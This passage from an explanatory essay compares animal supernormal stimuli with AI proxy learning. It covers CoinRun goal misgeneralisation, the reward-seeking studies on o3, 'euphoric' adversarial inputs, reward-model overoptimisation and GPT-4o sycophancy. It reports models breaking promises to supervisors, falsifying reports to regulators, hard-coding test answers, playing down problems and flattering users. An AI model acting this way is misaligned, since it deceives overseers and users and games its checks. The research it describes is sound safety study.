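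In these games, the cue stays within its old range and the benefit moves elsewhere, as it does for birds that settle in a sprayed wood. None of the games contains a supernormal stimulus, such as a giant coin that the agent prefers to a normal one.

### Skill without the right aim

An agent that fell into the first lava pit would also miss the coin, but through lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues count such failures separately, and they give a formal test for telling the two apart. Let τ be the agent's path through a level, G a goal it might have, and d a fixed rule of action that serves no goal. The test compares

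Σ p(τ | G) · p(G)  with  Σ p(τ | d) · p(d),

where the first sum runs over possible goals, the second over goalless rules, and p(G) and p(d) are how plausible each was beforehand. If the first sum is larger on average and the agent still earns little reward, it is pursuing a wrong goal. Researchers can then estimate which goal from

p(G | τ) ∝ p(τ | G) · p(G).

Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be "reach the right-hand end" or "get the coin", and it then runs past a coin to the wall. The probability of it doing this is 0.6 under the first goal and 0.05 under the second (both numbers are invented). The chance that it is trying to reach the end is then 0.6/0.65, or 92%. In a training level, the agent's path is equally likely under either goal, so the estimate would stay at 50% however many levels the researchers watched.

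A trained agent may also have more than one goal. The CoinRun network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is coming. Further tests suggested that the two had learned different proxies from the same training, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value a particular place.

Greater skill does not help an agent that has the wrong goal, just as flying better would not help a jewel beetle that is attracted to beer bottles. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans by predicting what its actions will lead to and judging how good each outcome would be. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but they can make the result worse if its judgements are systematically wrong, because it then reaches the wrong outcome more efficiently.

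Goal misgeneralisation is harder to identify outside such games. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that it occurred in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT competently answered some questions that its developers had not intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. A model would do this if it had learned to answer whatever people asked, because answers were nearly always welcome in training. But training may also have rewarded some harmful answers, in which case the fault was in the reward. In CoinRun, the reward was always correct, and researchers could move the coin to test which goal the agent had learned.

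### Language models that side with the grader

A narrow proxy works only in a narrow range of situations. One network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, a cue that helped only because the proportion of sick patients differed between hospitals. Training language models on a great variety of tasks should remove many such cues. But nearly all reinforcement learning tasks have a grader that scores the model's output, and a model can learn to pursue high scores from the grader.

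*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, also published a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore had to separate the grader's approval from the developers' intent, much as Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin.

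They did this by changing what a model believed. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described a fictional world in which the belief was true. One set might imply that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds a list in a single expression, and another that users prefer an explicit loop. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If r₁ is how often the first copy writes the single expression and r₂ how often the second does, then

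r₁ − r₂

measures how far the model sides with the grader. They did not just put the preferences in the prompt, because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test.

The swap is important because the documents in an earlier version described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style of code, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party each time.

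They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

The results for honesty were more worrying. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

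| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A gap in percentage points can mislead when rates are near 0 or 100%, because such rates have little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare odds for their coding results, calculated as r/(1 − r) for a rate r. The belief about the grader multiplied the early version's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 and the late version's by about 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

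The late version was already breaking its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to mostly keep its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. So its honesty was not evidence of a good goal.

However, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early version break its promise less often, probably because so much of their text was about honesty. The study also covers only one training run, and the finished models people use have had safety training. The rising trend on coding tasks was stronger in some tests than in others.

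In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect during a course but did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This may be because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Models also differ in how readily cheating spreads from one task to another. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it spread much more readily in gpt-oss models than in Qwen 3 models.

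Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference. They tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their graders. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned to cheat less thoroughly. Models can also learn such cheating without anyone encouraging it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes that models often learned to exploit. One game involved tampering with the reward, and another involved the model evaluating itself.

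### What varied training favours

Biologists use an equation devised by George Price to follow how a trait spreads, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait, z̄, changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is an individual's level of the trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how far the two go together. In training, the individuals are a model's possible outputs, and w is how much an update multiplies the probability of each one. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers tend to be more accurate. If rewarding accuracy makes each long answer 1.1 times as likely and each short one 0.9 times as likely, the covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1. Long answers rise from 50% to 55%, though nobody rewarded length. In a small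 simulated model, traits that went with reward became more common in this way and traits that went against it became rarer. A trait that no output displayed could not spread, however useful it would have been.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a related framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

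A simple count shows how this could happen. Suppose that training consists of T attempts spread evenly over N kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task occurs in a share a of the attempts at it, so training can reward the trick a · T/N times. Reasoning about the grader occurs in a share b of all attempts and works everywhere, so training can reward it b · T times. The general strategy gets more practice if

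N > a/b.

Suppose the trick occurs in one attempt in 100 at its own task, and reasoning about the grader occurs in one attempt in 10,000 at any task. The model then practices the general strategy more often than the trick once there are more than 100 kinds of task. The rarer the general strategy is at the start, the more kinds of task this takes. *Physics of RL*, a post about a more detailed toy model, reports a similar trade-off, in which greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. The argument assumes that what a model learns about pleasing the grader on one task carries over to others. If it does not, the model has to learn the general strategy again on each new task, and the strategy loses its advantage.

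The o3 results fit this prediction but do not test it. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run, so their models differed in how much training they had received, but the study did not deliberately vary how diverse that training was. A direct test would be to train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, using the same amount of compute, then measure the gap in each.

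The count also applies to any other strategy that works everywhere, including sincerely trying to do what the developers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would lead a model to perform as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that current misbehaviour increasingly resembles what these motives would produce, though the pattern is still somewhat incoherent. Its examples include hard-coding the expected answers to tests and playing down problems.

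### When the goal is the selection criterion itself

"Fitness" in these essays means success in training. A model that pursued it would be like an animal that deliberately tried to leave as many descendants as possible. Even an ancestral human who wanted descendants could not see which choices would lead to the most. A language model's training data includes descriptions of how developers train such models, and the model can sometimes find the grading program among its files. Training may therefore produce a system that pursues the selection criterion itself, which evolution almost never did.

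The desire for status is the closest thing in human evolution to a broad proxy of this kind, since it adapts to whatever a society admires. A model that learns what each new grader rewards would be similarly flexible.

Developers have intentions for a model, whereas evolution has none for an animal. A reward-seeking model fails those intentions when the grader rewards something else, or when the model classifies a situation as ungraded and so has no approval to pursue. A mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt loses them, so selection works against the mistake. Training doesn't correct a model that exploits a mistaken grader, because the exploit scores well on the only measure that training uses.

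This makes the remedy that worked in CoinRun much less reliable. Moving the coin in 2% of levels penalised agents that only ran right, but adding new kinds of task does not penalise a reward-seeker, which gets full reward wherever it correctly predicts what the grader will reward. If the grader rewards the wrong answer in 2% of cases, a model that follows the developers' intentions loses those rewards and the reward-seeker gets them. The same weak, steady pressure that trained the CoinRun agent to seek coins then favours the reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a model more about what its grader penalises. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

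Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. During training, developers tell the model that it may do whatever the flawed grader rewards. Exploiting the flaw then no longer breaks its instructions, so a model that tries to follow them loses less reward. The model can still generalise badly. Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI reports that adding a small share of training on beneficial traits to a mostly standard mixture improved behaviour well beyond the added examples, which resembles the effect of moving a few coins in CoinRun. But a reward-seeker would also behave well in an evaluation if it believed that the grader rewarded good conduct. To tell the difference, researchers would have to repeat the o3 study's test on the improved model and check whether it still behaved well after learning that its grader rewarded something worse.

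## Images and texts optimised to excite a trained network

For many networks, researchers can calculate an input that produces a very strong response, a technique called activation maximisation. Baerends and Drent, by contrast, had to paint 200 eggs and see which ones the gulls took. Nobody tested whether the CoinRun agent would prefer a giant coin.

### How the search works

Each unit in a network turns an input into a number, its activation. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and a(x) the activation of one chosen unit. The researcher freezes the network's weights, so that only the image can change, and starts from random noise. Software then works backwards through the network to find out, for every pixel, how much a slight brightening would raise or lower the activation. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇a(x). The researcher shifts every pixel a little in the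 direction that helps,

x_new = x + η · ∇a(x),

where η is a small step size, then recalculates the slopes for the new image and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. Ordinary training uses slopes in much the same way, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. If a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixel values, changing each value by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises the activation by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 brightness values. A person would hardly notice if each changed by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but if the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 (an invented figure), the activation would rise by nearly 20.

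This method needs the network's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a living brain. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, an alternative that doesn't need them. It uses a second network, the generator, to turn lists of numbers into pictures. XDream starts with 20 random lists, shows their pictures to the target unit and records its activation for each. Each list in the next generation combines parts of two earlier lists, usually ones whose pictures excited the unit strongly, and adds some random changes. Xiao and Kreiman ran this for 500 generations, or 10,000 pictures.

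Xiao and Kreiman use "super stimuli" for images that excite a unit more than any image in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.4 million photographs. They found super stimuli for the vast majority of the units they tried in seven networks. In one example, the final bred image produced an activation of 72.42, while the best ImageNet photograph produced 40.55. For a unit that detected loudspeakers, the photograph that excited it most showed a loudspeaker, but the bred image had only features reminiscent of loudspeakers and did not show a realistic object.

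The evidence here is better than it is for gulls in one respect, because no ethologist could compare a dummy egg with a million real ones. Xiao and Kreiman also report that XDream had produced images that made neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys fire more than a large set of natural images did. Super stimuli therefore exist for living neurons too, though faster firing doesn't show that the monkey prefers the picture.

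### An image that outdoes a photograph of a face

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the gradient method to a network that predicts, from a video, how active each part of a person's cortex will be. One of their targets was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Maximising that region alone tends to yield images that excite many regions at once, so they maximised

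J = (mean predicted activity in the face area) − (mean predicted activity elsewhere),

with a small penalty to discourage fine-grained texture.

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image produced a response in the model of the face area about four times as strong as the photograph did. But Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, and a different one might have narrowed the gap. They also did not scan anyone looking at the images, so these responses are only the model's predictions.

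They ran the search five times from different starting points, and facial features such as eyes, noses and mouths appeared every time. The image with the highest score was not clearly the most face-like. (In their published set, they replaced one of the five with the clearest face the method had ever produced, and they say so.)

The optimised image was grey because colour gave the search three times as many numbers to adjust, which it used to lay a fine pink and teal texture over the face. The colour image scored almost the same, at 0.343, but some of that score came from the texture, so it depended less on the face.

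### Euphorics

These studies excited one unit or one region. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues instead optimised inputs for the stated preferences of a whole language model.

They first needed a score. They gave a model two "experiences", such as transcripts of conversations laid out as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. It had to answer A or B. From many such answers they estimated a mean value μ for each experience and a spread σ. In a model of this kind, the chance of choosing A is

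P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If both spreads are 1, an experience that leads by 1 wins 76% of the time and one that leads by 3 wins 98% of the time.

They then searched for inputs that would win as many of these choices as possible, and called the results euphorics. For images, they used the gradient method. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, describes a run on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that accepts images. The score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image at around step 75, and settled near 4.5 within the 500 steps. Words can't be adjusted in tiny increments as pixels can, so for texts Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding wording that the model preferred.

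One euphoric text lists sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread, grass under bare feet and a loved one's hand. Euphoric images look like fine-grained noise to people, but models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. Ren and colleagues also made inputs that models strongly disliked, and advise against more work of that kind without broad support from the research community.

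Models preferred euphoric images and texts to outcomes that most people would consider far more important. When a model ranked 30 optimised images and 644 short texts together, it placed the euphoric images above at least 97% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". In settings that the Center for AI Safety calls contrived, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* also reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer.

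These results are weaker evidence about values than they seem, because the choices were hypothetical and the search selected wording specifically to win such choices. They do not show that a model would trade a real life for a pleasant paragraph.

### What else the euphorics changed

A further test measured whether a model would learn to seek out euphoric images. The model was given four options that looked the same, one of which led to euphoric images and the others to less attractive ones. It had to try each option once, then chose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

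This is the closest counterpart to the gull experiments, and in one way it is stronger, since the models had to discover where the preferred images were. The press coverage went further, with Gioino (2026) writing of "human-like levels of addiction" in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. But a model with any consistent preference would keep choosing the best of four options. Addiction usually involves continuing despite bad consequences, which the choice rates alone don't measure.

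Euphoric images also had effects they were not optimised for. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a 7-point scale, and their open-ended writing became more cheerful. The models were also less likely to end a conversation when given the option. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions did not fall meaningfully, so these changes were not just a sign of general impairment.

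In another test, the experimenters offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Compliance went up, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5.

Ren and colleagues take the way choices, ratings and cheerfulness move together as evidence of a real underlying property, which they call functional wellbeing. They leave open whether the models feel anything. A less interesting explanation for some of the pattern is that the measures all depend on the same mistaken reading of the image. If a model misreads an image as kittens and smiling babies, it will probably choose that image, rate it highly and write about it cheerfully, just as it might if someone had typed "kittens and smiling babies" into the conversation.

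### What the measures leave open

In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) examines this study and two others that claim to have found something like pleasure or emotion in language models. The Center for AI Safety supported his work with a fellowship, although one of the three studies is its own. Williams asks if the reported states do what pleasant and unpleasant states do in people and animals, whether or not anything is conscious of them.

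Some minimal conditions do hold. The models' choices are fairly coherent, and Ren and colleagues predicted them from the models' internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by a statistical model fitted to the choices themselves. The activity was present before anyone asked the model to compare anything.

But a preference need not involve pleasure, since a model might be disposed to choose something, or judge it valuable, without being in any state that works like enjoyment. It might also hold false beliefs about its own enjoyment, or be playing a part. Asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, and this may prompt it to answer as a character who can. The euphoric text fits this suspicion fairly well, because it reads like a description of what would make a person content. It mentions bare feet and a cup of tea, but a language model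 has no feet and cannot drink tea.

The measures also agree only moderately. Across 42 models, the average correlation between self-ratings and A-or-B choices was 0.47, though they agreed more closely in larger models.

Williams gives three reasons to doubt the evidence from ending conversations. The link between ending conversations and the preference scores was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may have learned both to end conversations on inappropriate topics and to say that such topics make them sad. Ren and colleagues also did not test whether directly changing a model's internal activity would be enough to make it end a conversation. Gilg and colleagues, whom Williams cites, did make such changes in a study of preferences between tasks. Pushing one model's activity along a "preference" direction changed which task it chose, but the same method had no effect in a larger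 model.

Williams thinks the test with four options also fails to measure what it was meant to. A person with a headache takes a painkiller to change the feeling itself, not something in the outside world. The models were choosing between pictures, so the result doesn't show that they were trying to change an internal state. In a footnote, Williams writes that euphorics are less like drugs than "like superstimuli". A better test would give a model three buttons that raise, lower or leave alone the internal activity that supposedly amounts to pleasure, with no picture or text to go by. If the model kept pressing the first button, and did so more when it started from a low level, that would be much better evidence that it was trying to change its internal state.

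*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), which appeared in the same month, takes a more favourable view. It argues that good experiments on such states are possible, and proposes tests for when it is reasonable to attribute one to a model. For instance, several measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The euphorics pass the first test to some extent, but the small changes in compliance are only modest evidence that they pass the second.

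Much of this dispute doesn't affect the comparison with animals, because a gull's preference for a giant egg is a supernormal response whether or not the gull enjoys sitting on it. The comparison does depend on whether the euphoric images exaggerate something the models learned to prefer or exploit an unrelated flaw in how they process images.

### Exaggerated eggs and adversarial images

Alternatively, euphoric images may be adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network makes a gross mistake. In the classic case, a change too slight for a person to notice causes a network to misidentify an object in a photograph. Ren and colleagues used nearly the same method, but they raised a preference score instead of the score for a wrong label.

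One explanation, from the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, is that such changes push an image outside the range of natural images. On this view, a network that is reliable within that range can be useless outside it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) quotes an early worry that networks build "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data" but fails on improbable inputs.

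The linear scorer from the pigeon section shows how this differs from exaggeration. Its two receptors had weights of 0.2 and 0. If we add a third receptor that is silent in every training example, training cannot adjust its weight, because that weight always multiplies zero. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value, say 0.3. Raising the first receptor from its rewarded level of 0.4 to its limit of 1 adds 0.12 to the score, while switching the third receptor fully on adds 0.30.

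An experimenter who varied only the first receptor would find an exaggerated version of the familiar stimulus. A search that could vary everything would get most of its gain from a receptor that had never been related to reward. In the first section's terms, p(x) is zero for both inputs, but the exaggerated stimulus lies further along a direction in which natural inputs vary, as eggs do in size, while the input found by the search lies in a direction in which they don't vary at all.

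Large networks probably fail in other ways too. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism. They suggest that a major cause, perhaps the main one, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features partly overlap. Suppose a real kitten adds 1 to a network's "kitten" signal, and each of 40 unrelated patterns adds 0.05 through this overlap (the numbers are invented). An image with all 40 patterns and no kitten would produce a signal of 2. They found that changing the amount of superposition in small test networks changed how easily the networks could be fooled.

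A green egg 50% larger than normal still looks like an egg, whereas a euphoric image looks like nothing in particular to a human. But human perception is a poor guide to whether an image is adversarial or supernormal. Black plastic doesn't look much like a stream to us, and the thin red rod that gull chicks pecked at doesn't look much like a gull, but both had an excess of something the animals used as a cue. The euphoric images apparently do look like kittens to the models. However, while researchers have identified and measured what the plastic has too much of, no one has identified a comparable property in the euphoric images.

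The contrast also comes partly from how people searched. Baerends and Drent tried objects that a person might make when thinking about eggs, and could not adjust a dummy point by point to suit a gull's nervous system. XDream's generator keeps its pictures fairly close to natural images, which may be why parts of them are recognisable. Bladon and Bent criticise such generators in general because a face-shaped result may come from the generator and not from the target. Animals might have adversarial inputs that no experiment could have found. One hint is the evidence mentioned in the 2019 review that images made to fool networks can also fool people who see them only briefly.

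An input's effect on other systems is better evidence of why it works than its appearance is. Large eggs attract both oystercatchers and herring gulls, and the red rod attracts the chicks of at least two species of gull, presumably because these species share the relevant preferences. But according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, a euphoric image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, even though one would expect most models to respond well to an actual kitten. This suggests that each image depends on peculiarities of the network it was optimised for.

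Their failure to transfer also sets euphoric images apart from typical adversarial examples. An image made to fool one well-known classifier can often fool another with a different design. Euphoric images are perhaps best described as a mixture of supernormal stimulus and adversarial example. The models have a learned preference for kittens and smiling faces that many inputs could satisfy, but the way noise satisfies it looks adversarial. The texts are much closer to the exaggerated egg, because they pile up pleasant details that anyone can recognise. They might also transfer better, though the finding about transfer concerns only images.

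The lack of transfer between models limits the harm for now. To manipulate a particular model with such an image, someone would have to optimise one for that model, and the gradient method requires the model's weights. Judging by the compliance test, they would gain little. According to the walk-through, this could change as models act more independently.

Developers can correct the fault through adversarial training, which adds misleading inputs to the training data along with the right answers. Like moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, this penalises errors that training previously left unpenalised. A new search may still find other misleading inputs, because there are far more possible images than any training set can cover.

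A search favoured these images for the response they produced, much as natural selection favoured the cuckoo's call. The Center for AI Safety concludes that "blindly maximizing AI preferences" is unlikely to produce outcomes people want. A similar problem arises when developers train a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score.

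## Chatbots trained against a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Labellers read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts its weights until the scores predict the labellers' choices. In the standard version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

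1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95% of the time.

The developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − λ · KL,

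where λ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much more likely the chatbot's present answers are than they were under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the chatbot now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 100 tries, KL is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

Training a chatbot against a learned reward shifts the distribution of the reward model's inputs, even if people keep asking the chatbot the same questions. The chatbot's answers change, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those the labellers compared. Suppose that longer answers are usually more complete among ordinary answers. The reward model learns to favour length, and the chatbot learns to write longer answers. Soon a typical answer is longer than any in the comparisons, and the reward model's training did not determine how it should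 score an answer that long.

Training also pushes this shift towards whatever raises the score. The chatbot is like a cuckoo chick and the reward model is like its foster parents, except that a frozen reward model cannot evolve a defence.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a learned reward goes on for too long. Using people would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead, and its scores defined true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

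Their simpler method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The divergence then depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of KL, true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the starting model, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone by d = α/β. The table works this out for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values.

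| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, the answer the reward model ranks highest out of 24 million would be no better on average than the chatbot's first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it only up to n = 60,000, where it still held. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

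Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. If the score were the true quality plus random noise of the same variance, quality would rise half as fast as the score and never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. In related experiments, they had seen chatbots write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. That kind of failure resembles a supernormal stimulus, because the answer has too much of a feature that used to indicate quality.

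Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Larger chatbots gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more, although this result comes from only two sizes. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

### How much more data helps

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

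√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no reliable gain, so the allowance should grow with the logarithm of the data.

Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles log M, which doubles the safe allowance but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The measured peaks fitted this rule well, but for the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so it is safer to conclude only that returns diminish steeply. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judgements, and they reweighted or selected answers from a fixed pool instead of training a chatbot.

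Developers now use other graders, including AI judges and programs that check whether code runs or a sum is right. Wang and colleagues argue that all of these lose information about what people want, since a program that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a proof from a lucky guess.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger;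 it forges me anew."

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chatbots on several reward signals and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

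The tests before release mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing them too much. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than their impressions.

By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement.

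For its next main model, OpenAI trained against sycophancy directly, by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the equivalent GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The second result is more convincing because the conversations were real, but a sycophancy score is itself a proxy that a model can learn to satisfy.

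### Flattery in newer models

Sycophancy persists in chatbots. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who is wrong, never gives in, and offers a new argument at each turn. The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which a chatbot had come to assert the user's false claim after 5 and after 25 turns.

| Model | False fact: 5 turns | 25 turns | Stereotype: 5 turns | 25 turns |
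|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In between 2% and 8% of the cases in the false-fact columns, the model did not know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its figures may be biased. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about whether traffic lights weigh cars, so the table is a better guide to how long a model holds out than to how often it fails in everyday use. It does show that a short test can miss most of the problem.

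Excessive praise is separate from excessive agreement, because a model can disagree with someone and still call them brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared the praise in each answer with what the user's contribution deserved, given the user's likely ability. GPT-5.4 praised too much in 15.1% of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9% when people offered moral reasoning but only 0.3% in chemistry. This is roughly what one would expect if flattery increases where graders have little basis for judgment except their own approval, though the study did not test this explanation. Deciding how much praise is too much is also partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers who judged the same answers agreed only moderately.

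Sycophancy has fallen on some measures and risen on others. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on requests for compliments. The average sycophancy score of the Flash models rose from 2.77 in version 2.0 to 3.66 in version 2.5, then fell to 2.64 in version 3.0. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. But researchers at Stanford got a different result when they retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. They found that nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. Губайловский reported their results in November 2026 in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

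### A flawed target or a wrongly learned one

A chatbot can flatter people because its training rewarded flattery, or because it learned a goal other than the one it was trained on. In the first case, training worked, but the developers chose the wrong target. The second case is goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun.

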